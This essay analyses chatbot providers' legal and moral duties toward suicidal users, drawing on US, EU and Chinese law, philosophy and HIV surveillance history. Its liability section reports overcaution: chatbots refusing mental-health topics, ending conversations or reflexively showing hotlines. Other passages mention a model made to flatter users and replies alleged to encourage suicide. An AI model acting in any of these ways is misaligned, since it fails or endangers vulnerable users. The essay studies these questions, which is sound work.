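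Oregon's second step is the most demanding. It requires a company to use clinical best practices to decide what its chatbot does when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after seeing the hotline number. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define this further intervention. It is also unclear what period "continues" covers. If it means the next message, the model can handle it within one conversation. If it includes a user who returns a week later, the provider has to link conversations by account, which anonymous analysis avoids.

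### Children, and the choice between checking ages and protecting everyone

California went much further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and to take reasonable steps against the risks they find (enacted text hosted by CalMatters, 2026). Most duties begin on 1 July 2027, and the largest companies need an independent audit by 2029. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

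If the company determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to himself, the law requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies would have to alert parents, but a company that doesn't want to contact families can choose the crisis line. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously harmed himself because of his conversations with the chatbot, it no longer has this choice and must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

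To apply rules for children, a company must either establish every user's age or treat everyone as a child. Treating everyone as a child protects users' anonymity, but few companies will impose the required restrictions on paying adults. Unless the company knows that a user is an adult, it must switch off the chatbot's memory of past conversations and limit the user to one hour per session and two hours a day.

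The law offers a way to learn a user's age without learning their name. Eichen and Leong explain that, under another California statute, operating systems will collect ages at setup and pass apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Web browsers might not provide this bracket, so companies may have to estimate ages from faces or check identity documents. If a company deletes what it collected, even these checks need not leave it with a list of names.

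New York enacted its own children's law on 28 October 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that it bans a dozen kinds of chatbot feature for under-18s from January 2027. The attorney general can sue for damages, and a court could shut down a chatbot or order data destroyed. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, adds that providers must offer a way to prove age without government identification.

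Chinese regulators have proposed rules that rely much more on identifying users. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation, which none of the American laws above requires. The provider would also have to contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details children and elderly users would supply when they registered. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a service with 100 million weekly users would need staff to take over conversations with about 150,000 people a week.

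### Whether liability makes chatbots worse at helping

Critics of the American laws think the laws will make chatbots less useful to people in distress. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* makes this argument, drawing on an article by Jess Miers, a law professor, and her student Ray Yeh. Even specialists often can't predict a suicide, so a provider can't know which conversations will lead to a lawsuit. It will protect itself by showing a hotline number at any hint of distress, ending the conversation or refusing to discuss mental health. Someone who already knows about the hotline may feel ashamed or dismissed. Miers and Yeh note that suicide prevention training teaches people to build trust before suggesting help.

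Miers and Yeh also think that defensive design would destroy much of the good that chatbots do. In a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion app, 30 said that it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13% of respondents aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and over 92% of those found the advice helpful. Both studies rely on users' own accounts and have no comparison group, and users' opinions of a chatbot are a poor guide to whether it harmed them. But the debate mostly concerns people who died, and it should also consider those who say that an app kept them alive. Miers and Yeh propose to shield providers from liability for mental health support, much as Section 230 protects websites that moderate users' posts.

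SB 243 lets people sue only over an injury that results from a violation of the law. Techdirt misreads this when it describes liability for any provider whose conversation is later linked to harm. A provider that maintains a sound protocol, publishes it and makes the required referrals hasn't violated the law merely because a user died. The law requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not at a hint of distress. It doesn't require the chatbot to stop talking, so a model can give the crisis line number, ask what happened and continue the conversation.

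The worry about incentives survives this correction. A missed referral may cost the provider a lawsuit, while a needless one costs only a little goodwill. Let p be the chance that a message is really suicidal, c the cost to the provider of a needless referral, and m the expected legal cost of a missed one. A provider that cares only about money will refer whenever

p > c / (c + m)

Suppose c is 10 cents. If one missed referral in 1,000 leads to a successful claim for $1,000, then m is $1 and the provider refers when p is above about 9%, which seems reasonable. But if one in 100,000 leads to a $10 million judgment for a death, then m is $100 and the provider refers when p is above 0.1%. At that threshold, up to 999 of every 1,000 people shown the number might not need it.

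Families can already seek multimillion-dollar judgments under negligence and product liability law. Those judgments matter far more than SB 243's $1,000 minimum, so repealing SB 243 would leave most of the incentive in place. A liability shield would remove that incentive only if it also blocked the families' suits, including suits over replies that encouraged someone to die. Legislators could instead protect a provider only for following a protocol that it had tested on real outcomes. A reflexive hotline message would then not protect the provider unless it helped. Oregon's requirement for clinically informed follow-up is a modest step in that direction, because a provider can't satisfy it by repeating the hotline number.

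The critics have a stronger argument against Adam's Law, which requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or attempting to treat the child's mental health. A cautious company might train its model to disengage as soon as a lonely 15-year-old starts to confide in it. But the law allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. OpenAI supported the law, so the company evidently expects to be able to comply.

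### Duties that start with one person

American law on child sexual abuse material is an example of a duty to act on individual knowledge. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The same section states that providers don't have to monitor users or search for such material. One reason is constitutional, because if the government forced providers to search, courts could treat them as its agents and throw out evidence they found without a warrant.

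Many providers search anyway. Anthropic made 15,079 of these reports in the first half of 2026, and about 84% of them (12,614) came from software that compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. A fingerprint match is strong evidence. A classifier has no comparable reference for a sentence about wanting to disappear, so a law requiring providers to report suicidal messages would send the authorities far more false alarms.

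A duty that depends on actual knowledge would also give some providers a reason to know less, because it doesn't apply to a company that never looks. This is why the scheme for abuse material relies on companies' willingness to search. The DSA's risk assessments reduce this problem for groups of users, since the company must investigate whether or not it wants to.

Article 18 of the DSA creates a broader duty to report. A company that hosts users' information must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If it can't tell which country is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol. Lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot service "hosts" what users type, though one that stores conversation histories looks much like a host.

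Suicide isn't a crime in Germany, so a user's plan to kill himself doesn't by itself trigger Article 18, though a plan to kill his mother would. A provider could therefore have to report the kind of threat alleged in the Soelberg suit but not the kind alleged in *Raine*.

German criminal law could also apply to staff who read users' conversations. It punishes people who fail to give necessary and reasonable help in an emergency, and German courts have applied this to some suicide attempts. If a reviewer in Berlin did nothing after reading that a user had just taken an overdose, a prosecutor might consider a charge. Knowing only that 0.1% of users are in crisis wouldn't support a charge, because that figure doesn't identify a particular emergency.

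### What privacy law says about identifying users

Under Article 11 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company whose purposes don't require it to identify people needn't collect or keep extra information just to comply with the GDPR. For example, a company that has stripped the account names from a research dataset needn't work out which records belong to a user who asks for a copy of his data. Providers may be tempted to cite this article as a reason not to identify anyone.

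Article 11 of the GDPR doesn't prohibit identification. It excuses a company only from duties under the GDPR, so it is no defence to a negligence suit or a DSA investigation. A provider that still stores conversations under users' accounts can't credibly claim that it doesn't need to know whose they are. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that data labelled with codes instead of names may be anonymous to an outsider who has no reasonable way to decode them. The same data is still personal data for the company that holds the key.

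A label such as "suicidal" is probably health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to process unless a specific exception applies. The ban applies even if nobody reads the result, so a company that sorts named accounts by mental state needs an exception just to calculate percentages. Explicit consent is one exception. German law has another for statistics, which lets companies use health data without consent if their interest substantially outweighs the individual's. A provider based in Ireland may have to rely on Irish law instead.

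Under the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the statistics exception comes with the condition that a company doesn't use the results or the underlying data to make decisions about particular people. A provider that counts suicidal users on this basis can retrain its model with what it learns, but it can't use the same analysis to pick out accounts and contact them.

The GDPR's exceptions for saving lives are narrow. Article 6 lets a company process ordinary personal data when necessary to protect someone's vital interests. For health data, Article 9 also requires that the person be physically or legally incapable of consenting. A user who has stopped replying after an overdose fits that condition, but a user who is still typing and could be asked fits it poorly. The exception also can't justify scanning everyone's messages in case somebody is in danger.

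British law is more permissive. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process health data without consent to protect children, or adults at risk, from physical, mental or emotional harm, if asking for consent would undermine that protection and there is a substantial public interest. A British provider could use this to justify looking for users in crisis, though it would have to show that a less intrusive method wouldn't be enough.

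California's privacy law treats data as de-identified if nobody can reasonably link them to a particular consumer, and if the business takes steps to keep them that way and publicly commits not to re-identify anyone. The law doesn't require a business to re-identify data. A provider that has made the public commitment can't trace the data back to users, even for a good reason, except to test whether the de-identification works. A provider that hasn't made that commitment and still stores conversations by account has more freedom, because state regulations let businesses use sensitive information, including health information, to protect people's physical safety if the use is necessary and proportionate.

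Before it promises anonymity, a provider should decide whether it might ever want to contact users. It can de-identify its research dataset and keep a separate, short-lived record for safety staff, as long as it tells users about both.

### Telling someone outside the company

The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law from 1986, generally bars companies that store or transmit the public's communications from disclosing their contents. If a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay, it may give the relevant messages to a government body, such as the police. The Act doesn't require this disclosure, so a provider that finds a user in danger and does nothing hasn't violated it.

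The emergency exception doesn't cover disclosures to relatives. The provider can't describe the conversation to them instead of forwarding it, because the law defines "contents" to include the substance or meaning of a communication. The provider would need another exception to tell a user's sister that he is suicidal. The most obvious is his consent, which he could give in advance by naming her as a contact.

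All this assumes that the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for email and computer storage, and a provider could argue that it is the recipient of messages typed to its model and so has more freedom to pass them on. Until the courts settle the question, a cautious provider will act as if the restrictions apply.

### One finding in two places

Suppose a provider finds signs of crisis in 0.1% of its weekly users. With 5 million weekly users in California and 10 million in Germany, that is about 5,000 people in California and 10,000 in Germany. Its chatbot meets California's definition of a companion chatbot, and the European Commission has designated the whole service under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

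| | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the finding itself | No statutory duty for adults; risk assessments for children from July 2027 | A duty to assess and reduce the risk from January 2027 |
| Responding in the conversation | A referral for anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts | No equivalent statute, but an obvious measure under Article 35 |
| Reporting or contacting anyone | For a child in imminent danger, a linked parent or a direct crisis connection | A report to the authorities if a suspected crime threatens someone's life |
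| Finding out who the users are | Allowed for safety, unless the provider has promised not to | Only with a legal basis that covers health data |

In California, the provider should compare the number of flagged users with its referral records. Suppose the chatbot showed a crisis line to only 3,500 of the 5,000 flagged users. If a third of the remaining 1,500 flags are correct, as in the earlier example with a specificity of 99.9%, the chatbot failed to refer about 500 people who had expressed suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured as a result could claim at least $1,000 per failure. The provider can fix the fault for everyone by adjusting the trigger, without identifying the 500. But it needs to know how many were children, because from July 2027 the same fault could expose it to penalties for each child affected.

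The German finding requires a wider response, in which the provider must ask whether its model contributes to these crises. It can't tell that from a good referral rate. It might run a randomised trial like the one described earlier, then adopt the safer model across the EU. If it obtained the 0.1% figure under an exception for statistics, it can still do all this, but it can't search the results to identify the 10,000 accounts.

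If the provider also wants to contact Germans in crisis, it should ask for their explicit consent when they are well. It could offer a setting that lets the provider check for signs of suicidal planning and message a friend the user has chosen. Users must be able to refuse without losing access to the chatbot, and to change their minds later. Many of those most at risk will never turn the setting on. For them, the provider will have to rely on the chatbot's replies while they are still talking to it.

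## What the provider owes morally

The law leaves some vulnerable users without a remedy. In the randomised trial described earlier, the worse model caused 300 extra crises, yet none of those 300 people could win a lawsuit on the statistics alone. Most American chatbot laws require only a referral for adults in crisis. The provider may still owe these users something morally, because it could easily help them, because its product hurt them, or because it invited them to rely on it.

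### Rescuing someone you can't pick out

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) describes a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and save the child, even if his clothes get muddy. Singer draws this from a general principle: if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also offers a weaker version, which lets us refuse if we would have to give up anything morally significant. Muddy clothes aren't morally significant, so the passer-by must act under either version.

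Singer was writing about refugees from East Bengal, whom his readers could not have identified. He thought it made no moral difference whether the person we can help is a neighbour's child or a Bengali "whose name I shall never know". A donor needs only a charity that will find the refugees. In the same way, a provider doesn't need to know who its suicidal users are, because it can help them through its model's replies.

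Suppose a lifeguard at a murky lake learns from a sensor that one or two of the thousand swimmers are in trouble, but she can't see which. She could throw in some floats, which would mildly annoy the other swimmers, or drag everyone ashore, which would ruin the day for hundreds and might injure some. She should throw the floats, because although not knowing who is drowning makes some kinds of rescue more harmful to the other swimmers, it doesn't excuse her from the kinds that barely affect them. For a provider, showing a helpline number is like throwing the floats, and sending the police to every flagged user is like dragging everyone ashore.

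Singer's principle has the drawback here of giving the provider's own users no special claim. Reading the conversations of everyone in OpenAI's weekly estimate would take about 2,500 full-time staff. If each cost $60,000 a year, the total would be $150 million a year. The best malaria charities save a life for very roughly $5,000, so the same money could save about 30,000 people. At the world's average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million users. The reviewers would have to prevent more than 40% of them to save as many lives as the malaria charities, so on Singer's principle the company should probably give the money to the charities instead.

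Many philosophers think instead that we may choose which strangers to help, unless we come across someone in immediate danger whom nobody else is likely to save. Chatbot providers are sometimes in that position. Laura Reiley wrote in the New York Times in 2025 that her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had told only ChatGPT she was suicidal until about two months before she died, when she told her parents. A provider with an aggregate finding can assume that some of the people it has counted have told nobody else either. That gives it a reason to help them that not every rich company has.

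### Whether a missing name weakens a claim

People are more generous to a victim they can picture. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more than twice as much when they read about one hungry girl in Mali as when they read statistics about millions of hungry people. *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, collects essays on whether this preference is justified.

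Knowing people's names can't justify giving them priority. If a mine collapses on twelve people and the company has lost the list of who was on shift, the rescuers should dig just as hard. Philosophers who would give priority to identified people usually appeal to something that tends to accompany identification, such as a concentrated risk. A trapped miner will almost certainly die without help, whereas a clean-air rule may save each of a million people from a one-in-a-million risk. Contractualists, who judge a policy by whether any individual could reasonably object to it, compare what each person stands to lose instead of adding up the losses. On this view, the miner can have the stronger claim even if a clean-air rule would save more lives. In the collection, Johann Frick examines what this means for HIV programmes that must choose between treating patients and preventing a larger number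 of infections. Eyal argues against giving concentrated risk any weight in itself.

A provider might use the contractualist argument to excuse itself. The made-up provider from earlier has 100 million weekly users, about 62,600 of them suicidal. Suppose a safer model would prevent ten suicides a year. That would lower the average user's annual risk by 1 in 10 million, which may seem too small to justify making the chatbot more tiresome for everyone.

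But the risk looks thinly spread only because the provider doesn't know who is in danger. If all ten deaths would have been among the suicidal users, the safer model cuts their average risk by 1 in 6,260, about 1,600 times the average cut across all users. Those suicidal users already exist, and most of them know that they are suicidal. They are like the miners on the lost list, so the provider should weigh their claims by the danger they are in, not by the average.

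The people a new model will harm after its release are closer to truly statistical victims. Who they are may depend on chance events that haven't happened yet, and Caspar Hare's chapter discusses cases in which there is no fact about who would have died. But if a model is sure to harm some of its users, each of them will suffer the whole harm, not a small fraction of it. Lisa Heinzerling, who writes about environmental law in the collection, has long objected that calling people "statistical" makes it easier for companies to treat killing them as a cost of business.

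### Harm without a named victim

A provider that keeps running a harmful model is harming people, which is worse than failing to rescue them. Many people who reject Singer's principle as too demanding still think that we must not injure others, even when stopping is expensive. The provider can stop without knowing who the vulnerable users are, because it can change the model for everyone.

The provider may also owe something to the people it has already hurt. In the trial, the worse model caused 300 of the 1,800 crises among its users, but perhaps nobody can tell which 300. The provider could give each of the 1,800 a sixth of what it would owe someone it had certainly harmed, or spend the same total on crisis care open to all of them. Some people would receive money for a crisis the model didn't cause, and others would receive too little, but the provider would at least pay for the harm it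 had done. The American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries makes a similar compromise. For certain listed injuries, families don't have to prove that the vaccine caused them, and a tax on each dose funds the awards.

The vaccine comparison also applies to a harder case, where a model prevents more crises than it causes, say 500 against 300. We accept vaccines that occasionally injure people, provided patients know about the risk and no safer version would protect them as well. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, didn't meet that standard, because users could have had most of its benefits without the flattery. Other trade-offs may be unavoidable. A warm manner might keep one lonely user alive and make another dependent. A provider that faces this choice should warn users about the risk and keep looking for a model that does less harm.

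Most providers won't have evidence as good as this trial, and may have only a correlation, like the one OpenAI found between worsening moods and bad replies. A provider in this position should make cheap, reversible fixes straight away and run a trial before making costly ones. Because it put the product on the market, it can't fairly leave the research to the people the product may be hurting.

### A duty to know

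A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or a lawyer, who has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that AI companies have this relationship with people who use their assistants for weeks or months. The company controls how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users can't check how the company uses this control, and they come to depend on the company as they share more of their lives.

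Lange, a philosopher in Munich, accepts that having power over people who depend on it isn't enough to make a company their fiduciary, since employers have that kind of power and aren't fiduciaries. The company must also have undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act for the user. He thinks a company does this when it designs a chatbot to seem attentive and concerned, regardless of its terms of service. The commitment is strongest in products built for companionship or sensitive advice, but he would include a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and told a great deal about themselves. His argument probably doesn't cover someone who opens a chatbot for the first time in the middle of a crisis, so the provider's duty to that person has to rest on a duty to rescue or a duty not to cause harm.

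Lange derives four duties from this relationship:

- **Loyalty.** The provider mustn't put its interest in keeping users engaged ahead of their welfare.
- **Care.** It must make competent decisions about users and acquire the knowledge to do so.
- **Candour.** It must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, including about material changes before they happen.
- **Good faith.** It may change the product only for purposes consistent with the relationship that users entered.

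The duty of care matters most for aggregate findings. A user who reads one reply at a time may not notice that she has been losing touch with reality for months, but the provider could see the pattern across many users. Lange concludes that a provider breaches this duty if it could detect such a pattern and doesn't, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. A negligence suit requires an injury, but on Lange's view OpenAI's failure to search for distress in the spring of 2025 would be a wrong in itself, if it could have searched at a reasonable cost.

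Lange wouldn't let the provider alone decide what is reasonable. He wants reviewers with no commercial ties to the provider to examine its monitoring systems and cost estimates, and to be free to publish what they find. He also wants the provider to write down in advance what it will do about a worrying pattern, and who is responsible.

A provider might try to escape the duty by building a system in which it can't detect harm and then citing privacy. According to Lange, a design chosen to protect privacy legitimately limits what care requires, but a provider that chose the design to avoid learning of harm has evaded its duty.

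Good faith limits what a provider may do with its knowledge. Lange imagines a company that retrains its assistant to push back on users more often because the company thinks this is better for them. The company expects to lose engagement, announces the change in advance and gives its reasons. Lange still considers this a breach of good faith, because users never authorised the company to impose its own idea of what is good for them. He compares the company to a trustee who invests competently but lets her ideology guide her investments.

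In that example the company has no evidence of harm. If an aggregate finding provides some, the duty of care favours a change. But if the old model harms one user in a thousand, the other 999 may reasonably prefer to keep it. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. He allows changes made to comply with the law, prevent abuse, or protect children and third parties, as long as these are the company's real reasons. If a company acts only on its own view of users' welfare, he asks for a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose.

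An optional setting won't protect a man who believes his chatbot is sentient, because he will choose the version that agrees with him. It would help to distinguish correcting a fault from imposing a way of life. Users never agreed to flattery that a company trained into its model to keep them talking, so the company may remove it without asking. It has less authority to ban romantic role-play for all adults, and should justify such a ban with evidence of serious harm. Lange recognises that it takes judgment to tell an impaired user from one who merely disagrees with the company, and suggests that outsiders check that judgment too.

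### Objections to treating providers as fiduciaries

In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" for their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to shareholders. They argued that a company that makes its money by capturing attention couldn't be loyal to its users without abandoning its business, so they expected courts to weaken the duty. They also feared that the flattering label would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up the largest companies.

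Lange tries to avoid these problems by covering only extended use of AI assistants and by presenting his duties as an addition to regulation. He also accepts the demanding conclusion that a company must stop a conflicted activity if it can neither remove the conflict of interest nor keep it from affecting decisions about users. He concedes that keeping the conflict out of those decisions is harder for chatbots than for financial advisers, because engagement may be tied to what the model is trained to maximise.

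The objection about shareholders is weaker for some AI companies than it was for Facebook. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects. But users can't sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Lange offers a standard for running a company, not a legal remedy, so Khan and Pozen's doubts about enforcement still apply.

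Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, makes a separate case for fiduciary duties, based on the way chatbots imitate human advisers. He argues that the company that makes a chatbot can owe users loyalty even if a tool can't. He also argues that a loyal chatbot need not be overbearing, since a good adviser can warn someone about vaping and still answer questions about it. Erickson thinks a fiduciary chatbot should not share users' information with third parties without the users' explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances. A provider that accepts this role therefore takes on a duty of confidentiality as well as a duty to look for harm.

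### Knowing without watching

A provider has to observe users more closely to discover harm they can't see, and Lange acknowledges that this gives it more power over them. His proposal may require closer observation than he suggests. He wants providers to monitor whole populations of users, but the harms that worry him build up over months, and a provider can find them only by connecting each user's conversations into a record of that person's mental state over time.

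Lange says the duty of care can yield to other considerations and will conflict with privacy, encryption and consent, but he doesn't resolve the conflict. His test of the provider's reasons is also easy to cheat, since every company will say it acted for privacy. Outsiders can check that claim against the company's conduct. A provider that deletes conversations before its safety staff can study them, but keeps copies for training or advertising, is evidently willing to hold the data.

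Privacy and knowledge also conflict less than they seem to. Even if all conversations stay on users' own devices, software on each device could check for signs of crisis and send back a yes or a no that is deliberately unreliable. Say it reports the true answer three-quarters of the time and the opposite answer one-quarter of the time. A single "yes" then reveals little, since it can raise a suspicion of 0.15% only to about 0.45%. But if q is the share of devices that report "yes", the provider can still estimate the flagged rate:

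flagged rate = 2q − 1/2

With 100 million users and a true flagged rate of 0.15%, the estimate will usually fall between 0.13% and 0.17%. With one million users, the margin of error would be larger than the rate itself. The provider would also have to limit how often each device reports, because repeated answers would gradually expose the user. It should ask users' permission first, since they chose a service that keeps their conversations private. Smaller providers could survey volunteers instead. If providers have a duty to know whether their product is hurting people, those that can't read conversations would have to use methods like these.

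### Blood tests without names

Health officials have faced a similar problem with HIV. In unlinked anonymous testing, a laboratory takes blood left over from another test, permanently removes the patient's name and tests the blood for the virus. The researchers then know that some of the patients have HIV but not which ones, so they can't inform them.

New York State began testing newborns this way in November 1987 (Abramson 1999, *Passing the Test*). Hospitals already took a drop of blood from each baby's heel to look for inherited disorders. Newborns carry their mothers' antibodies, so the same blood showed whether the mother had HIV. Officials didn't ask for consent, because the women who refused might have differed from those who agreed, which would have distorted the results. *Conducting Unlinked Anonymous HIV Surveillance in Developing Countries* (Rennie, Turner and colleagues 2009)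 gives the rest of the usual justification: removing names protected patients' confidentiality, the laboratory would have thrown the blood away anyway, and the epidemic was an emergency.

The lack of treatment made it easier to accept that the women wouldn't learn their results. Rodney Hoff, who designed a similar survey in Massachusetts, said in 1988 that his survey was ethical for this reason and that officials would start identifying patients as soon as they could treat infected infants.

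The New York survey did lead to help. It found HIV in about 4% of the women giving birth in Harlem and two other poor areas, well above the 2.5% that officials had expected. Within four weeks of the survey's start, the state required family planning and prenatal clinics that served more than 300,000 women a year to offer HIV counselling and testing. Any of those women could then learn whether she had HIV, which she couldn't learn from the survey.

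In 1990 a state symposium set conditions for putting names back on the newborn tests. Treatment had to help infected babies substantially, families had to have access to care whatever their income, and the test had to detect infection in the baby itself, unless the treatment was safe for babies who had only their mothers' antibodies. Voluntary testing also had to have failed. It was struggling in 1991 and 1992, when between 14% and 66% of women at the state's clinics agreed to a test, although a programme at Harlem Hospital persuaded more than 90%.

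In 1994, a trial showed that the drug zidovudine, given to mothers and their newborns, cut transmission of HIV from 22.6% to 7.6%, according to HRSA, a US health agency. But the mother had to start the drug during pregnancy, before a newborn could be tested, so the result didn't clearly favour naming the babies. Several doctors' groups that had supported compulsory newborn testing now preferred to counsel all pregnant women and encourage them to take a test.

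Politicians found the newborn survey harder to defend. Nettie Mayersohn, a New York legislator, accused the state of using babies for statistics while denying them treatment. Abramson points out that the state had no list of infected babies and that any mother could ask for a test. But critics compared the surveys to the Tuskegee study, in which American officials watched hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. In March 1995 two congressmen proposed making states disclose newborns' results, and in May the federal government suspended its national survey. *How Politics Undermines Good Science*, a Los Angeles Times editorial condemning the decision, says the survey had by then collected more than 12.5 million samples in 45 states. New York continued its own survey, and in February 1997 began testing every newborn by name and telling mothers the results.

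Britain continued with unlinked testing. *The ethics of unlinked anonymous testing of blood* (Kessel, Datta and colleagues, 2012) reports that Britain had tested about 10 million samples since 1990. Posters and leaflets told patients that they could opt out, which helped only those who noticed them. British experts told the researchers that the survey had revealed many undiagnosed infections, and that this had helped make HIV testing routine in antenatal care unless a woman declined. The Netherlands used unlinked testing only with consent, and Norway never used it.

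International agencies also kept supporting unlinked tests of pregnant women in poorer countries, including places where treatment had become available. Rennie and colleagues warned that this invited accusations of a double standard, since the United States had stopped such tests on ethical grounds. They thought the method could still be ethical and suggested offering confidential voluntary tests alongside it. *Vitamin A supplements, routine immunization, and the subsequent risk of Plasmodium infection*, a study of African children, describes surveys that did something similar. Adults didn't receive their HIV results but got cards for free testing elsewhere. If a child tested positive for malaria in the same survey, the staff told the parents and treated the child immediately.

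In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's AIDS programme held a meeting on whether surveys should return HIV results. Baggaley, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Routine feedback of test results to participants in clinic- and survey-based surveillance*, report that some attendees wanted everyone who was tested to learn the result, while others thought people should be free to decline it. The second group worried that people who already knew they had HIV would refuse to take part if they had to receive the result, which would make the measured rate too low. Attendees agreed to work towards returning results routinely. WHO's (2017) guidelines on the ethics of surveillance recommend returning HIV results to people who consent and referring those who test positive for care. They add that publishing results is no substitute for acting on them.

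### What carries over to chatbots

Before treatment existed, health officials could say that a woman would gain little from learning her result, but a provider can't say that about suicidal users, because crisis lines and therapy already exist. Like New York, the provider should use the aggregate finding to make help available to everyone who might need it. It can do this more easily than the state could, because its chatbot can offer help as soon as a user mentions suicide, without a clinic visit.

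New York's conditions for identifying babies are also a good starting point for deciding when to single out users. The provider should have evidence that contacting people helps them, and the people it contacts should be able to get care. Contact mustn't do much harm to people the classifier flagged by mistake. The provider should also have first made a serious attempt to help users during the conversation. Harlem Hospital's success suggests that a voluntary approach may fail because staff do it badly, so if users ignore the helpline number, the provider should try a better reply before it concludes that it has to contact them.

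The comparison fails on anonymity, because the New York officials couldn't have traced a positive sample to a mother, whereas most providers can trace a conversation to an account. Mayersohn's accusation that the state knew who was infected was false, but a similar accusation against a provider that stores conversations by account might be nearly true.

Even the HIV researchers sometimes found it hard to keep results anonymous. At one site that Rennie and colleagues describe, two midwives realised that a woman had tested positive and broke the survey's rules by giving her name to an organisation that could care for her. They wanted to help someone they had met. A provider's reviewers will feel the same pressure to help when they read a suicidal user's messages, so the provider should decide what they may do before they read any.

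Telling users the result may also be less useful than it was in HIV testing. A woman might have no idea that she had HIV, but a suicidal user already knows that he is suicidal, and a delusional one may not believe the provider.

Health officials also hadn't caused the epidemic, whereas a provider may have caused some of the distress it measures, so the provider has a stronger duty to act. But it has a weaker claim to people's data. WHO argues that people ought to contribute to public health surveillance, sometimes without consent, because everyone benefits from it. A company that also uses conversations to improve a product it sells can't expect the same of its customers. It should ask their permission or show them that the analysis protects them.

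## What social media platforms did with similar knowledge

Social media companies resemble AI providers more closely than health officials do, because they run commercial products, store what people write under their accounts, and have found signs in their own data that some users were suicidal or that the product was hurting them. They have responded with police visits, alerts to friends and blocked searches, and in other cases they have done very little. American juries began to judge the results in 2026.

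### Facebook's search for suicidal posts

After several people broadcast their suicides on Facebook's live video service, the company began testing software in March 2017 to find suicidal posts that nobody had reported. That November it extended the software to most of the world.

Facebook's engineers explained in 2018 how they detected posts that suggested a risk of suicide. Searching for phrases had flagged people who wrote that they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves, so the engineers trained classifiers on posts that reviewers had already judged. One classifier scored the post. Another scored the comments underneath, because a friend who writes "Tell me where you are" is probably worried. A random forest, an algorithm that pools the results of many decision trees, combined these scores with details such as the time of day. Benjamin Goggin reported in Business Insider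 in 2019 that each post received a score between 0 and 1.

Reviewers read the posts that scored high enough. They could show the writer a helpline number or pass the case to specialist staff, who could call the emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Facebook then had about 2.3 billion monthly users, of whom about 200,000 would die by suicide in a year at the world's average rate. Even if every visit had saved a life, the system would have prevented fewer than 2% of those deaths.

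Nobody outside Facebook knows how many lives its suicide-prevention system has saved. Ian Barnett and John Torous, who study digital health, complained in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019 that the company had published too little for anyone to judge whether the system was accurate or helped people. Natasha Singer described one police visit in the *New York Times* in 2018. An Ohio woman told an officer that she wasn't planning to kill herself, and he told her that she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody. Facebook would presumably count her among the people it had helped first responders reach, so a count of visits can't show whether the system was accurate or helped people.

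Facebook could have learned more about whether its reviews helped, without experimenting on anyone, by comparing people whose posts scored just above the threshold for review with people whose posts scored just below it. The two groups were at almost the same risk, so if the first group did better over the following months, the reviews were probably the reason. Facebook never published such a comparison.

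Facebook left the EU out of its suicide-risk scoring because such scores look like health data under European privacy law. In November 2020, Adam Mosseri, the head of Facebook-owned Instagram, announced a reduced version for EU users. The software could automatically hide or remove a post to protect other people from disturbing content, but it couldn't send the post to reviewers who might call for help for its writer.

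Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses software to find suicidal posts and says it contacts emergency services when someone is at immediate risk. In February 2026, it announced that it would alert parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide or self-harm. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, warned that these alerts could do more harm than good.

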